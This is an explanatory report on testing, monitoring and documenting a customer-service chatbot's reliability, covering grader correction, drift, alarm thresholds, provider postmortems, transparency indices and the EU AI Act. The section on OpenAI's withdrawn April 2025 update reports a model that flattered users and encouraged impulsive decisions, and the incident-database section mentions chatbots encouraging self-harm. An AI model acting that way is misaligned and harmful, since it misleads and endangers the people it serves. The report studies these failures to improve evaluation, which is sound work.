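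Some graders are much better than others. On JudgeBench, a set of hard grading tasks, *Reliability without Validity* reports agreement scores of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A grader that does well in English may do worse in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual work and on languages with few digital resources, and found that they tended to trust graders too much and often used only one.

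### Correcting the grader's count

The shop can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often the grader makes them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right replies that it passes. The corrected error rate is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 12% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%. For 1,000 replies, rounded to whole numbers, this means:

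| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is wrong | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Reply is right | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The grader misses 18 errors but raises 45 false alarms, so its raw error count is too high. With this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true error rate is 20%, and above that the raw count is too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. The 2025 paper uses it to estimate the share of correct answers, so it reverses the meanings of sensitivity and specificity used here.

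To estimate the two figures, people have to mark some replies that the grader has also marked. Suppose the grader flags 40 of the 50 replies they mark wrong and passes 95 of the 100 they mark right. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true error rate then runs from about 2% to 14%, even if the grader has marked 10,000 replies. Running the grader on more replies would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the grader flags right replies. If people marked another 300 right replies and the grader still passed 95% of them, the interval would shrink to about 6% to 13%.

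The shop may not need the grader at all. If about 9% of replies are wrong, staff would have to mark more than 500 random replies to find 50 errors, and that sample alone would give an interval of about 7% to 12% for the error rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to beat direct marking with the same amount of human effort, although a grader did better than direct marking on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

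A grader is more useful if an organisation can measure its mistakes once and then use it on every new version of a chatbot, but this only works if the grader marks each version equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where correcting for a grader's mistakes made the comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

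The correction made the comparison worse because the grader was much poorer at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a total of 1 is no better than guessing. The formula divides by the total minus 1, so when the total is close to 1, a slight error in sensitivity or specificity causes a large error in the result.

Measuring the grader's mistakes separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A better method starts with the accuracy people find in a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts it according to how the grader's marks on that sample differ from its marks on the rest. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

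If prompt B makes the refund chatbot's replies longer or friendlier, the shop can't assume that a grader it checked on prompt A's replies will mark B's equally well, so staff need to mark some replies from both. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each version and making weaker claims when they are low or differ widely. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the shop would do better to mark a few hundred replies by hand.

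## How does an organisation notice that reliability has changed?

Suppose the refund chatbot passes its test with an error rate of 2%. That result covers one configuration, one mix of questions and one point in time. A few months later, the chatbot may behave differently even though nobody at the shop has changed it, or customers may ask it things the test didn't include. Engineers call both changes "drift".

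### Why a passed test expires

The provider may update the model, sometimes without changing its name. OpenAI's safety comparisons, for example, list an original version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a May update and a June update.

An update can also make answers less accurate. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT in October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a version meant to give shorter, less flattering answers. In OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six measures, though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The new version also scored lower on HealthBench, a set of health questions, with 48.2 out of 100 compared with 50.4 for the old one. Anyone who tested free ChatGPT in mid-October was therefore testing a version that OpenAI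 replaced two weeks later.

Updates often improve one capability and damage another. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing while concentrating on reasoning and coding. The better benchmark scores a provider announces are therefore weak evidence that the refund chatbot has improved.

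Even when the model stays the same, a fault in the servers that run it can make its answers worse. The shop's documents also go out of date, and the chatbot will keep quoting last year's refund policy until someone replaces that document.

Finally, the mix of questions customers ask may change. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 11% of questions about sale items and 1% of all others. If 10% of questions are about sale items, the overall error rate is 2%. If that share rises to 40% in January, the overall error rate rises to 5%, even though the chatbot answers each kind of question as well as before.

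### What practitioners find hard to monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied how organisations monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included staff from federal agencies and experts from companies, universities and civil society. The paper describes six overlapping kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table applies these to the refund chatbot.

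| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of replies with a wrong deadline |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How often the order database fails to respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to trick the chatbot into promising a refund |
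| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether replies respect customers' legal rights |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers lose refunds more often |

For functionality, practitioners mostly struggled with methods. Workshop participants asked how to set a baseline for detecting a decline and a threshold for acting on it. Practitioners also often lack ground truth. Dolin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that correct answers for a system in use often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The shop can at least check answers against its own policy. Some declines appear only over long periods, so detecting them requires more record-keeping.

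Human factors had the longest list of obstacles. Organisations often don't know who uses a system, what they want or how their behaviour changes. One participant pointed out that the stakes are different if the users are children or doctors. The refund chatbot's error rate could stay at 2% while customers gradually stopped checking its answers, so each error did more harm. A test of the chatbot alone wouldn't reveal this. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

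Rao and colleagues record these problems but don't offer a method for solving them. They list how often to monitor and who should do it as open questions, though laws settle some of this for certain systems. Their evidence shows what specialists find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is or which kind of monitoring works best.

### A routine for the refund chatbot

Without an agreed standard, the shop has to design its own routine. It can begin by logging the whole configuration with each reply, including the documents the system retrieved. It should also keep a dated list of changes. If errors increase on a Thursday, staff can check whether someone edited the prompt on Wednesday.

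The shop can rerun a fixed set of test questions every week and after every known change. It should send them through the live website, because a test copy may have different settings. When the refund policy changes, staff need to update the expected answers, or a chatbot that still gives the old deadline will keep passing.

The marking has to stay constant too. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and tests change. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published HealthBench scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test. If the shop uses a model to grade the chatbot's answers, an update to that model could make the chatbot appear to get worse.

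A fixed test can't detect new kinds of questions, so staff should also mark a random sample of live replies each week against the current policy. The two checks are useful for different changes:

| What has changed | Rerunning the fixed test | Marking live replies |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has updated the model | Can reveal a decline | Can reveal a decline |
| A server fault affects a few requests | Often misses it | Often misses it |
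| The policy has changed but the chatbot's files haven't | Reveals it only if staff update the expected answers | Reveals it if staff mark against the new policy |
| Customers ask more difficult questions | Misses it | Can reveal it |

The fourth part of the routine is to collect corrections from customers and staff. A specific complaint, such as "it told me 30 days but the receipt says 14", can reveal a fault that neither check covers. Ratings are harder to interpret because customers may rate an answer by whether they like it, not whether it is correct. For example, a customer who is correctly told that sale shoes aren't refundable may click thumbs-down.

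Ratings also come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, but only 2% of the satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied. The shop gets 18 positive and 10 negative ratings, so 36% of ratings are negative although only 10% of customers are dissatisfied. A sudden change in this share could still be worth investigating if people's rating habits haven't changed.

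### The privacy cost of logging

The logs that help staff find errors also contain information about customers. For example, someone returning a medical device might describe an illness. Removing names doesn't always make a log anonymous, because times and details of activity can still identify a person. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which automatic tools for detecting personal information missed much of the sensitive material.

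Providers can instead study summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. But summaries lose the detail needed to find out why a particular answer was wrong, which Clio's developers call a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Similarly, if the shop deletes purchase dates to protect customers, staff can no longer work out whether the chatbot gave the right deadline.

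As a compromise, the shop could keep the configuration details for every reply, but keep the text only for a random sample and for conversations that customers report. A few authorised people could mark the sample, and the shop could delete it after a fixed period. The shop would hold much less personal information, but would be less able to investigate old errors.

### When should the alarm go off?

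The shop also needs to decide how many errors in the weekly sample should trigger an investigation. If it marks *n* replies and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is:

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Adding up these chances for every number of errors at or above the alarm level gives the chance of an alarm. The table shows the results when the error rate stays at 2% and when it rises to 5%:

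| Replies marked each week | Errors that trigger the alarm | Weeks with a false alarm at 2% | Weeks in which the alarm catches the rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 or more | 1.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 14% | 74% |
| 400 | 15 or more | 1.6% | 90% |

If the shop marks 100 replies a week and sets the alarm at six errors, it would take 2.6 weeks on average to notice the rise, with a 14% chance of still missing it after four weeks. Lowering the alarm to four errors would catch the rise sooner, but would cause a false alarm about once every seven weeks, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Marking 400 replies a week would catch 90% of such rises in the first week with few false alarms, but would take four times as much work.

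Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay would do. At 20,000 conversations a month, the rise from 2% to 5% produces about 140 extra wrong replies each week. If most only send customers to the wrong web page, 100 marked replies may be enough. A single very serious error, such as advice to keep using a dangerous product, should trigger an investigation whatever the weekly count.

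An alarm doesn't identify the cause. Staff should first check that the marker hasn't become stricter, then rerun the fixed test and look at what customers are asking. If the chatbot still gets 98% of the fixed questions right but the share of customer questions about sale items has quadrupled, going back to the old prompt won't help.

Where switching back would help, the shop should decide in advance who can do it and under what conditions. That person needs to be available at weekends and have a copy of the last configuration that worked. If the provider no longer offers the old model, the shop might instead send some questions to staff until it has tested a new configuration.

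### A flattering update at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it days later because it was too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several signals the company had before the release.

Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk but had no test for it in its release process, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

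The favourable signals shared a weakness, because users can prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used for training, then judged the finished model partly by whether users liked it, so the same preference could influence both the training and the test. OpenAI thinks the added ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

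OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

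It is hard to know how much weight the testers' comments deserved at the time, even if they look decisive in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A sensible response would have been to delay the release and write a test for whatever was bothering them. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its process and promised to block releases on the basis of such comments even when the measurements look good.

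The shop's fixed test could easily miss a similar change unless some of its questions include a customer's mistaken belief.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs.
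- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave unlikely tokens a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A change to the code that selects tokens, also in late August, exposed an error that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

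At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. The company's standard tests hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic investigated in late August because complaints kept growing.

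A weekly sample would probably have missed the first fault in its early stages too. Suppose the refund chatbot sends 0.8% of its requests to a faulty server, and every one of those replies is wrong. Its error rate rises from 2% to about 2.8%, and an alarm set to go off at 15 errors in a sample of 400 replies would do so in only about 15% of weeks. If 16% of requests went to the faulty server, the fault would be obvious.

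The shop couldn't explain the errors from its own logs either, since the model name, prompt and settings would all look normal. It would depend on the provider to explain the cause, and might have to wait for that explanation. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), posted on 9 September, quotes a notice in which Anthropic dated the Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic later reported that the fix hadn't reached all of its own platform until 16 September, so the notice was incomplete.

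In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on the systems that customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because specific examples had helped it tell the three faults apart.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar decline the following year had nothing to do with a new model or faulty servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool:

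| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour without use | 26 March | 10 April | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

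The first change was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about it. In its tests, results had been only slightly worse and waits much shorter. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change after users complained.

The bug in the second change got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Staff also often used a different version of the tool from the public. The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the instruction's effect only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

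A drop that small is easy to miss. On a 200-question test, it might mean that eight answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. By the paired test described earlier, a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

As in 2025, reports from users led Anthropic to the faults. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had started editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults the company found.

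Laurenzo could measure this shift without knowing which answers were right. The shop could similarly track the length of the chatbot's replies, how many documents it retrieves and how often it passes customers to staff. A computer can easily count these for every conversation. A sudden change would give staff a good reason to mark 400 replies that week instead of 100, though it wouldn't prove that more answers were wrong.

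## What should be recorded and passed on, and who is obliged to do it?

The shop learns a good deal about its refund chatbot from testing and monitoring, but at first only the few people who did the work know what they found. If they leave, their colleagues may repeat the tests or keep trusting results that no longer hold. A written record can prevent this. The provider, customers and companies that build on the same model could also use parts of it.

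### A record for the refund chatbot

The record should let a reader work out what the shop tested, how well the chatbot did and when to stop relying on the result. An invented one could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's version of 3 August 2026, with automatic updates switched off |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the shop's prompt, from 1 September 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, low reasoning |
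| Sources and tools | Refund policy of 1 September 2026; order database |
| Test | 400 random questions from customers' emails, one reply to each; two members of staff marked them on 14–16 September 2026 |
| What counts as an error | A wrong rule, or a missing condition that could change the customer's decision; passing the customer to staff doesn't count |
| Overall result | 8 errors, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.0% to 3.9%) |
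| Sale items | 4 errors in 40 questions, or 10% (4% to 23%) |
| Everything else | 4 errors in 360 questions, or 1.1% (0.4% to 2.8%) |
| Rewordings | Of 100 questions in five wordings each, 93 got a right answer every time |
| Known failures | Leaves out that sale shoes must be unworn; confirmed a customer's mistaken belief in 3 of 20 extra questions |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; conversations of more than five messages |
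| Advice | Customers should ask staff about sale items |
| Invalid after | Any change to the model, prompt, settings, policy or tools; 15 or more errors in a weekly sample of 400; or 31 March 2027 |

Sale items made up a tenth of the questions but half of the errors. A customer asking about boots in a sale should therefore expect a wrong answer about one time in ten, compared with the overall rate of one in 50, although 40 sale questions are too few for a precise estimate. Listing what the shop didn't test helps keep readers from assuming that the 2% error rate also applies to customers who write in Polish.

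The shop might respond to these results by making the chatbot pass all questions about sale items to staff. The shop would then need a new record, because the prompt would be different and the chatbot might start passing on other questions it used to answer correctly. The fixed end date is a precaution against changes nobody notices, such as a slow shift in what customers ask.

A customer needs only the advice from the record, while whoever edits the prompt needs the whole record. Another shop that uses the same model could add the known failures to its own tests, but it couldn't assume that the 2% figure applies to its own use.

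### From model cards to system cards

Providers have published records of their own for several years. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format, the model card, so that people could compare models before choosing one. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), a card was meant to be a page or two long, with results for different groups of people and conditions as well as an overall score. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal, including the model's version, how the developers measured its performance and which data they used to test it.

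Mitchell and colleagues gave two examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each does a single task, so a buyer can learn most of what they need to know from a short table of error rates. A language model can do thousands of tasks, and each deployer adds its own instructions and documents. A table of the same length would cover only a small part of what people use the model for.

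Some evidence suggests that people take notice of model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But downloads don't show whether people relied on the model for the right tasks. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect. A customer using the shop's chat window, for example, is unlikely to look for the model card.

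The companies with the most capable models now publish system cards, some more than a hundred pages long, that describe the model and its safeguards. Most of the results in them come from benchmarks and safety tests that the provider ran on its own configuration. OpenAI's HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, for example, can help a hospital compare models on a fixed set of health questions, but they don't show what share of patients would get a wrong answer from the hospital's own chatbot. Providers can also revise their scores, as OpenAI did with these, so anyone who copies one into a record should note the date.

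### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much AI companies disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

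The researchers chose the indicators and the companies, then asked each company for a report on its practices. They scored the answers and gave the companies a chance to clarify them. Six of the 13 companies didn't submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, but people reviewed everything the agents found.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most published some tests of what their models could do, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A deployer therefore can't rule out that a model did well on a benchmark partly because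 the questions were in its training data.

The average score had been 58 in 2024. New companies can't explain the whole fall, since the scores of six companies that took part in both years fell by an average of 15.5 points. Stricter criteria might explain some of it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers replaced some indicators and made several others harder to meet. But some companies also became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

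The Index measures openness, not reliability. A company that published a terrible error rate could score a point for it, and one with an excellent model could score nothing for keeping its tests secret. Several indicators do resemble entries in the shop's record:

| Entry in the shop's record | Closest indicator in the Index | What the shop would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A change log and a policy for versions | Notice before the model changes |
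| Instructions | The standing instructions for at least one product | Its own prompt |
| Test result | Tests of capability, published at release | A result for refund questions |
| Known failures | Tests of risks | Failures in similar customer services |
| Reports from use | A summary of user feedback | The number of conversations behind it |

Even a provider with a perfect score would leave the shop to fill in most of the last column. This isn't unreasonable, since the provider doesn't know the shop's refund policy. The first row is different because only the provider knows when it is about to change the model.

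### Why incident counts are not error rates

Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm from many systems, so they are a good place to learn what can go wrong. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and draws heavily on the news, and the OECD runs a monitor based on news articles. A shop could find the Air Canada case there, which involved bad advice about bereavement fares, and write a similar test question about a risk it had never considered.

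The number of incidents in a database is much harder to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it mixes three things: how much people use the systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. Suppose these figures apply to refund chatbots in one country:

| | First year | Second year |
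|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong replies | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of wrong replies that someone reports | 0.5% | 1% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |

Reports doubled although the error rate halved. Dividing the number of reports by the number of conversations helps, but still gives one report per 10,000 conversations in both years. This hides the improvement because people became more likely to report an error. The comparison works only if reporting habits stay about the same.

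Reporting rates for AI incidents are likely to change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that more public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is the larger effect.

The databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event for anyone to report. Every account in its data came from a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than a child. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases which rely on the media over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small shop's chatbot could therefore make the same mistake as an airline's for years without being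 recorded.

Even what counts as one incident varies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, counts a coordinated attack as one record, however many victims it had. Its largest group of records came from a single research website, and it seldom includes cases where safeguards worked. Its developers therefore warn against using its counts to estimate how common failures are or how risky a company's products are.

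Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 were individual cases, so the other six, which included safety tests and a general warning from psychologists, must account for nearly all of that year's estimate. Neither the number of entries nor the estimate shows how much more often chatbots failed in 2025.

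Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. The shop could ask how many of the customers who ask the chatbot about refunds get a wrong deadline each month. The analyst then estimates harm and use separately. If use is growing while harm per use is falling, as in the table above, the researchers call the trend "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. If both are growing, they call it "escalating" and say it needs urgent attention. The researchers advise analysts to report that the evidence is too weak when even experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100.

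These labels can still mislead. Mengesha and colleagues take a falling rate of harm as a sign that safeguards are working, but the rate could also fall because many new users ask easier questions.

The organisations that use AI systems have better data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should work with them to get audit results and records of near misses (errors caught in time). Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while the equivalents for AI in healthcare are less standardised. The shop's weekly sample already records how many replies staff marked, so ten shops using the same definition of an error could compare their rates without waiting for errors to be reported in the news.

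### Fault reports, shared prompts and checklists

Outsiders can also report faults directly to a provider. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in a language model. Each report was in effect a short scientific argument, so judging it took about as much care as a small peer review. The organisers returned most reports after quick initial checks and fully reviewed only those that passed. They most often returned a report because it gave an example of a known kind of failure but didn't show that the failure was systematic.

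This standard makes sense for systems that everyone knows are sometimes wrong. If a customer sends the shop one wrong answer about gift cards, it may be one of the 2%. But if someone asks 20 different questions about them and gets ten wrong answers, a 2% error rate almost certainly doesn't explain the result. A useful fault report therefore includes the exact prompts, the date, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Most customers won't go to this trouble, so staff would need to test promising complaints properly themselves.

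Outsiders may also keep quiet if they fear legal trouble. The Transparency Index gives companies credit for explaining how to report a flaw, for rewarding people who find flaws, and for publishing their policy on legal action against researchers who test models in good faith. None of these practices obliges a company to fix a reported flaw or warn its other customers.

Shared prompt collections have the opposite bias from incident databases, because people tend to share the prompts that worked. A typical entry leaves out the model version, the number of attempts and the failures. Sadrieh found that the best prompt often varies from one question to the next, so an entry like this is an idea to test, not evidence that the prompt will work.

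Professional checklists cover more complete information. In medicine, for example, TRIPOD-LLM lists what researchers should report when they study a language model, so that readers can judge the result and repeat the work. Such lists mainly reach people who publish studies, and a hospital that tests a system for its own use may never fill one in. A completed checklist also doesn't mean the system performed well.

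### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives some of these records a legal basis. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some products with safety functions also count as high-risk, but an ordinary refund chatbot does not.

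In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed some of the Act's duties and postponed others:

| Part of the Act | Who has to do what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models inform companies that build on them | Since 2 August 2025 |
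| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems supply instructions for use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems monitor them | Postponed to the same dates |

The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 53 matters most to the shop. If the shop builds its chatbot on a general-purpose model, the model's provider must give it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Providers of models already on the market when this duty starts have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XII sets the minimum content, including the tasks the model is for, its release date, the kinds of input it accepts and the data used to train it. The list doesn't include an error rate, so a provider could cover every item without telling the shop how often the model is wrong.

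Article 13 comes much closer to the shop's record. The provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions the level of accuracy it tested and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Under Article 26, the deployer must then follow the instructions, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Knowledge would therefore pass both ways between the provider and, for instance, an employer that uses AI to sort job applications.

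The Omnibus changed only the start dates of Articles 13 and 26. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Some private employers could therefore use an older system for years without receiving the instructions these rules require.

The European Union has weakened the duty to train staff, citing in part the burden on small companies. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The shop could probably comply by giving staff a short talk about the known failures in its record, since this kind of information helped people in Cabrera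 and colleagues' experiments.

A new passage in Article 25 mentions "known limitations and failure modes". It applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The original provider then has to tell that company about the faults it knows of. But the duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers seem likely to add such a sentence to their terms.

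The Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that many harms don't count as serious. They add that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after release but doesn't specify a method for analysing the data. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

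### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these duties. Its best-known guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund chatbot, this could mean naming someone responsible for it, listing who could lose money through a wrong answer, testing it, and deciding what to do about the results. The framework is voluntary unless someone else requires it, for example a large customer that writes it into a contract.

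Some states have gone further, but their laws are aimed at very different systems. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a handful of leading developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and don't require public disclosure of incidents. An error such as a wrong refund deadline is far too minor to be covered.

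EU and US rules for an ordinary chatbot therefore differ less than the length of the AI Act suggests. A European shop that uses a chatbot has a right to some information about the model, but neither EU nor US AI law requires anyone to measure how often the chatbot misleads customers.

### Who answers for a misleading output?

A company with no duty to measure its chatbot's errors may still have to compensate customers for them. A clear example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after the journey.

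Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts in Canadian law. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and the company must have made the statement negligently. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found all five. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48. He received the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total.

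The answer from Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided that this didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another or to check one against the other. The case shows that checking may still be wise, but the tribunal didn't make the customer bear the loss for not checking.

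It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but didn't specify what reasonable care would have been. The decision doesn't mention any tests of the chatbot. If the shop made a similar mistake, it could show that it had tested 400 questions, found an error rate of 2% and told customers to ask staff about sale items. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The answer might depend on whether the shop had tested the subject of the wrong reply.

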